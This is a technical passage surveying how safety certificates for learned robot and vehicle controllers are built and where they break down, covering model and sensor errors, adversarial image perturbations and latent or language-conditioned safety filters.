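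### Two car controllers that failed the check

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this method to a car on a highway. The envelope requires the car to be able to stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can at any moment. It also allows reaction times and braking power to vary within bounds. KeYmaera X checked the main proof in about 15 seconds.

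They then trained a network in a standard highway simulator, and it failed verification. After 3.6 hours, the tool had found 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour. The network's car crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 simulated runs in which the front car made an emergency stop and the network's car could brake no harder than its guaranteed minimum. The simulator's ordinary traffic rarely brakes hard, so this situation hardly ever arose in training.

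Prebet and colleagues trained a second, smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and made emergency stops common during its training. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs in which the car in front braked, but verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions. When simulations started from one state in each region, the car crashed 4,852 times in ordinary traffic and 8,713 times when the car in front braked. In 221 of these cases the car crashed even if it braked, which they traced to the simulator's coarse time steps. Braking would have prevented almost all the other crashes.

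Therefore, neither network has a certificate, but the researchers could also use the proven envelope as a run-time filter. With this filter, the first network had no crashes in the emergency-stop test.

A network trained to steer through verified sets must still be checked, as with set-based training. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) compute a series of sets around a planned motion. From every state in one set, some allowed command leads into the next, whatever the disturbance. They then train a network to steer through the sets. The proof shows that a suitable command exists, but the network may choose a different one, so its guarantee is only statistical.

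### What each design forbids

For each design, the table gives the shortest distance from the wall at which the braking robot may still be driving at 2 m/s, with the example settings above. For FaSTrack, this is the planned point's distance from the wall. The best possible controller needs 1.33 m.

| Design | What the learned part chooses | Distance at 2 m/s | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
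| Funnel library | One of the stored motions | 2.5 m | Every motion not in the library |
| FaSTrack | Any path at limited speed | 2.7 m | Narrow gaps, or high speeds |
| Trajectory design | The parameters of a plan | 2.5 m | Plans outside the family |
| Logical envelope | The command itself | 2.0 m | Commands outside the envelope |

A larger library allows more motions but takes longer to compute and search. Suppose the braking robot's library has funnels for planned speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s, each with an inlet that extends 0.25 m/s to either side. If a push slows the robot to 1.5 m/s, it is outside every inlet, even if it is far from the wall.

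With FaSTrack, a robot can go through narrower gaps if its planned speed is lower. Halving the braking robot's planned speed cuts the error bound to a quarter, but the robot must then drive slowly even in open space unless it switches between planners with different error bounds.

The envelope comes closest to the best possible controller here, but only because the braking robot has a simple formula for its stopping distance. Someone has to find and prove such a formula for each new robot. Cars and aircraft have well-studied rules of this kind, but a legged robot on rough ground has no comparably simple one. The network must also be verified again after any change, whereas a network that only picks funnels or plans can be retrained without repeating the verification. Teuber and colleagues say that the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited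 time.

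## Checking the model and the sensors behind the certificate

Every certificate so far, from the funnels to the logical envelope, is a proof about a model. If the real robot brakes more weakly than the model assumes, it can hit the wall even though the proof is correct.

Suppose the braking robot carries a payload that cuts its strongest braking from 2 to 1.6 m/s². The worst disturbance then leaves it with 1.1 m/s² of deceleration instead of 1.5, and the distance it needs to stop from 2 m/s grows from 1.33 m to 1.82 m. If it starts braking at that speed 1.5 m from the wall, it is safe according to the old certificate but hits the wall at 0.84 m/s despite full braking.

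Sensor errors have a similar effect. Suppose the range sensor can read up to 0.1 m too long and the speed sensor up to 0.1 m/s too low. When the robot measures 2 m/s, its true speed may be 2.1 m/s, which takes 1.47 m to stop. The measured distance must therefore be at least 1.57 m. With the payload as well, it must be 2.10 m. In general, the robot is safe if its measured distance p̂ and speed v̂ satisfy

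p̂ > e_p + (v̂ + e_v)² / (2(b − D))

Here b is the strongest braking, D is the disturbance bound, and e_p and e_v are the largest sensor errors. Engineers have to measure or assume all four numbers.

### Setting the disturbance bound

A model error can count as part of the disturbance. The payload reduces braking by at most 0.4 m/s², so raising the disturbance bound D from 0.5 to 0.9 m/s² gives the same stopping distance of 1.82 m without changing the braking deceleration b.

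An engineer can choose D from physics by listing everything that can push the robot and adding up the limits. A slope of 2.9° alone accelerates the robot at 0.5 m/s², so the example's bound leaves no room for a draught there. A ramp that rises 1 m in 12, which is common for wheelchairs, accelerates it at 0.8 m/s². This approach assumes the list is complete and the robot never meets a steeper slope or a stronger draught than the engineer expected.

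D can also be set to the largest residual in a log, where a residual is the difference between the measured acceleration and the one the model predicted. If the logged and future residuals are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the largest of 999. With ten readings a second, that could still happen about once every 100 seconds. Exchangeability fails when conditions change, so a log from level floors gives no bound for ramps. Residuals from the same run also tend to be similar, so 999 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

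A learned error model lets the disturbance bound vary with the state. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), the robot measures the disturbance at the states it visits. Gaussian process regression, which fits a curve together with a confidence interval, then estimates the disturbance at other states. The interval becomes the disturbance bound, and the safe set computed from it is valid with high probability. That probability is correct only if the true disturbance varies as smoothly as the regression assumes, but the disturbance can change abruptly at the edge of a patch of ice.

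*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) learns the dynamics with an ensemble of neural networks and adds a state-dependent bound on the remaining error. Such a bound can be too small in situations the training data did not cover.

### When the bound breaks during a run

The robot can keep comparing predictions with measurements while it moves. If they differ by more than D, a monitor can raise D and switch to the corresponding smaller safe set. A similar check kept the learning drone out of the fan's airflow.

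A smaller safe set helps only if the robot is still inside it. The payload weakens braking, so it has no effect while the robot cruises. The first large residual may appear only when the robot brakes at the edge of the old safe set, 1.33 m from the wall, but with the payload it needs 1.82 m to stop. A short braking test far from the wall would reveal the problem in time. Comparing the acceleration just before and during the test cancels the effect of a steady slope.

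A disturbance that varies from place to place causes a similar problem. *From Space to Time* (2025) discusses learned value functions that take the disturbance bound as an input, so the robot can switch to a new bound without recomputing the function. It notes that an earlier method of this kind assumes the same bound everywhere and at all times, and would not preserve safety where the disturbance varies by location. If the braking robot measures at most 0.2 m/s² on a level floor and lowers its bound to match, then at 2 m/s it starts braking 1.11 m from the wall. If a ramp that adds a push of 0.8 m/s² toward the wall begins at that point, the robot hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s. A monitor that uses only past residuals would not prevent this collision, though a map of the slopes would.

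### Dynamics known only through a simulator or data

Modern simulators can reproduce a walking robot's contacts with the ground, but often provide no equations to put into the Hamiltonian. Chilakamarri and colleagues instead simulated only the extreme commands. This is too conservative for a car that can skid, because braking and steering as hard as possible is a poor choice, so they also trained a network to predict the Hamiltonian from the state and the slopes of V. For each training example, they simulated up to 10,000 random commands and kept the best result.

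They tested this on a simulated quadruped with a learned walking controller. An encoder compressed the joint angles, foot contacts and similar variables into two numbers, leaving eight state variables in total. They applied the statistical test from Lin and Bansal, allowing at most 0.1% of the claimed safe states to fail. The verified safe set excluded 8.4% of the states with the trained Hamiltonian, 17.5% with a learned dynamics model and a disturbance bound, and 34% with only the extreme commands. In a cluttered space, the robot went through a gap when the trained Hamiltonian was used as the filter, but took a detour with the learned dynamics model.

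The test draws its runs from the simulator, so its bound applies to the simulated quadruped. If the real floor is more slippery, the bound no longer holds.

Recorded motions can replace the simulator. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) uses recorded motions to compute a lower bound on the Hamiltonian, which gives an inner approximation of the safe set. The method needs a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to another. The bound loosens with distance from the nearest recorded state, so the method is very conservative where data are sparse.

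*Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) avoids the Lipschitz constant by assuming that the dynamics are a sum of known functions with unknown coefficients. For the braking robot, the model could be v' = θu + d, where θ is 1 without the payload and 0.8 with it. Braking tests at low speed narrow the range of θ, and that range also applies at 3 m/s. If the brakes fade at high speed, the assumed form is wrong and extrapolating from the low-speed tests is unjustified.

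### Including perception errors in the proof

Many robots estimate their state from camera images with a neural network. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2026), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the estimation error e as a second opponent alongside the disturbance. The controller π is fixed and acts on the estimate x + e, so the Hamiltonian becomes

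min_d min_e ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d)

Finding the best controller under such errors is harder, because the usual best command depends on the exact state. Lin and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

If the controller is a simple formula or a table, the minimum can be computed exactly, and the result accounts for the worst sequence of errors. If the controller is a network, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN bounds the network's commands over all estimates within the error bound. The calculation then uses the worst command in that range. Apart from the usual grid errors, this can only make the result more conservative.

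In their first test, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from a wing camera, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. Lin and colleagues set bounds on the network's errors using a test set of simulated runway images. With bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors, the aircraft's starting state was safe for 20 seconds. At 99.7%, the original steering gains failed, but other gains still passed. Each calculation used three state variables and took at most 2 seconds.

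The proof doesn't apply to a run in which an error exceeds the bounds. If 0.32% of images caused such errors independently, and the camera took ten images a second, 47% of 20-second runs would include at least one such error. Most of these runs would probably still be safe, because an error on a single image rarely causes an aircraft to leave the runway.

The other test was a lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 m per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. Bounding the network controller's commands took about 30 minutes, and computing the value function took 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues used the value function to calculate how long the rover can safely leave its lights off in each state. They also simulated a conventional version of the controller, with 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid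 state, but the simulations missed many unsafe states.

In a simplified rover problem, the set-propagation tool NNV produced unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from the grid-based method, and it took about 15 minutes rather than 27 seconds. The problem had only three state variables, which suits a grid. NNV also replaced its set with a box after every step, which is a common cause of sets growing far too large.

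### Filtering when someone attacks the sensors

An attacker can change an image slightly so that the network's estimate is badly wrong. The filter in Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, assumes that the attacker can change each sensor value by at most ε. At every reading, it does the following:

1. Use CROWN to bound the state estimate over all observations within ε of the received one.
2. Add the estimator's ordinary error bound. The resulting box contains the true state.
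3. Pass the proposed command only if the next state has a value of at least zero from every state in the box, under every disturbance.
4. Otherwise, apply the command whose worst case over the box is best.

On a similar taxiing problem with 8 × 16-pixel images, Rober and colleagues let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.021, about 2% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack drove the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but not with it. Each step took 0.032 s. A strip of tape on the runway could change a few pixels by far more than 2%, so the proof would not cover it. A second test used distance readings from four landmarks and let the attacker change each reading by up to 0.05, and a one-variable example used attacks of up to 0.2.

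The proof also assumes that the same direction of command is safer for every state in the box near the edge of the safe set. This holds for the braking robot approaching the wall, because braking harder always helps. It fails if a cart follows closely and the robot can't tell whether the wall or the cart is the greater danger. The box must also be small enough, and the filter can check this only while running, because the box depends on the image. The theorem covers a single command variable. The landmark test had two, but they could be handled separately.

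For part of the taxiing run, the box extended beyond the edge of the safe set. The aircraft stayed safe because the filter steered fully to the right, which was the safe direction for every state in the box.

### Learning the dynamics and the failures from images

Both methods need a state model. A robot arm lifting an open bag of candy has none that is practical, because the state would have to include the shape of the bag and the position of every piece. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn everything from images instead:

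- An encoder turns the images into a list of numbers, called the *latent* state.
- A *world model* predicts the next latent state from the current one and a command.
- A classifier, trained on images that people have labelled, judges whether a latent state shows a failure. Its output serves as the margin g.
- Reinforcement learning finds the value function from motions that the world model predicts, using a discounted update.

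The resulting *latent safety filter* overrides a command if the value of the predicted next state is too low. For the candy bag, the latent state has about 98,000 numbers. The training data were 1,300 recorded motions, including 150 deliberate spills.

A controller trained to lift the bag from the wrong end spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs on a real arm. With the filter, it spilled candy in 4, losing a single piece in 3 of those. With so few runs, the true failure rate with the filter could be as high as 51% at 95% confidence. The filter also worked on bags of the same candy in other colours, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented these stiffer bags as similar to the training bags, although the world model had not been trained on how they move.

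A classifier's margin is nearly flat on both sides of the failure boundary, so the slopes of V are little help in choosing the better command, as described earlier for grid solvers. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) addresses this problem and builds a blending filter that works from images. On a real arm, 80% of runs completed the task safely with this filter, compared with 38% with a switching filter.

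### Which guarantee is lost

An ordinary certificate relies on a stated model, disturbance bound and failure set. In a latent filter, the model is a network without an error bound, and the failure set is whatever the classifier labels as failure. Even a perfectly computed value function would prove only that predicted latent states can avoid the classifier's failure set. Extending that proof to the real robot would also require proving that the real latent states stay close to the predicted ones and that the classifier's failure set contains every real failure, and nobody has proved either. The value function is also learned, so the filter lacks a sound proof even within its own model. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter lacks formal assurances for these reasons.

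A perfect world model would not be enough either, as Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove with a small example. With numbers filled in, it is

x₁' = u,  x₂' = x₂,  margin = 1 − x₁ − x₂

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂. In two runs, x₁ starts at 0 and u stays at 0. In the first, x₂ starts at 0 and the margin stays at 1. In the second, x₂ starts at 0.01 and grows to 1.48 in 5 seconds, and the margin falls to −0.48. The latent state and commands are identical in both runs, and the latent model predicts the latent state exactly, so no monitor that uses only these signals can distinguish the runs.

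If the hidden variable shrinks instead, with x₂' = −x₂, it never exceeds 0.01 and an additional margin of 0.01 is enough. In general, a latent certificate needs one margin for the world model's prediction error and another for how much the true margin can vary between states that share a latent state. Estimating the second margin requires access to the true state, which these robots lack.

### Calibrating and monitoring a latent filter

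A statistical guarantee is still possible. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) set the filter's threshold using 598 unsafe actions held out from training. With this threshold, the filter accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most 2%, provided that the action is exchangeable with those 598. Those actions were random, so the bound doesn't yet cover actions that a planner picks deliberately.

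The average also hid a serious defect. In their test, a ball had to get through a maze containing a block that only the camera could see, but the world model's encoder had discarded the information about the block. The filter accepted 1.8% of unsafe actions overall but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it never distinguished the safe scene from the unsafe one. It also rejected 30% of the safe actions, and the ball reached only 39% of its goals. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the filter accepted 2.9% of the block-related unsafe actions and rejected 16% of the safe ones. The ball reached 72% of its goals, as many as without a filter.

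Another precaution is to watch the world model's errors during a run. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats a state as unsafe when several learned models disagree about what happens next. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that the models can agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal simulated a car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The models' disagreement stayed low, and the car crashed.

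Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one it infers from the next image. Recent errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value in that ball. On the slippery patch, the errors grew, the ball expanded, and the filter steered away in time. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, for runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs. They don't prove a limit on collisions, and the errors they allow for could all occur just before one. The comparison also can't reveal anything that the encoder drops, such as x₂ in the example.

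### Safety rules in words

A new failure set normally requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter for many failure sets, and the user picks one at run time by supplying an image of the failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, August 2026) replaces the image with a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The table gives the share of runs with a spill, a toppled block or a forbidden collision.

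| Test | Runs | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, candy bag, real arm | 15 | 73% | 27% |
| Nakamura and colleagues, lifting a block from between two others, simulation | 50 | 36% | 20% |
| Tabbara and colleagues, moving a block past obstacles, simulation | 50 | 76% | 46% |
| Tabbara and colleagues, wiping a table among obstacles, simulation | 50 | 84% | 72% |

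The language filter responds to the sentence. When the controller drove the arm towards each of two objects in turn, the arm touched the forbidden one in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With objects that were new to the filter, collisions with the forbidden one rose to 52%. The filter also reduced the share of dirt the robot wiped away, from 62% to 6%.

Poor vision explains only part of the failures. When the filter received exact object positions instead of images, the collision rate was 48% for wiping and 46% for moving the block. Training in these tests also used a hand-written distance to the forbidden object instead of a learned failure set. Tabbara and colleagues had tried eleven vision-language models as failure detectors. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe scenes but only 56% of the failures. They state that their filter does not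 guarantee that the robot obeys the sentence.

### Failures that are hard to write down

Nakamura and colleagues argue that latent filters address failures that are hard, if not impossible, to specify by hand, such as coffee overflowing when a robot pours too fast or dishes falling out of a cupboard when it pulls out a mug. They say it would be extremely difficult to write down the failure set and the dynamics for the candy bag, even with the exact position of every object. Without an unproved filter, a robot doing such tasks would realistically have no filter.

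This is a good reason to use a latent filter, and the candy results support it, but it doesn't justify relying on one for failures that engineers can specify, such as the arm hitting a person or exceeding its joint limits. A robot can apply a latent filter first and a proven filter last, so that an error in the latent filter can't override the proven one. If the two conflict, the arm avoids the person and spills the candy.
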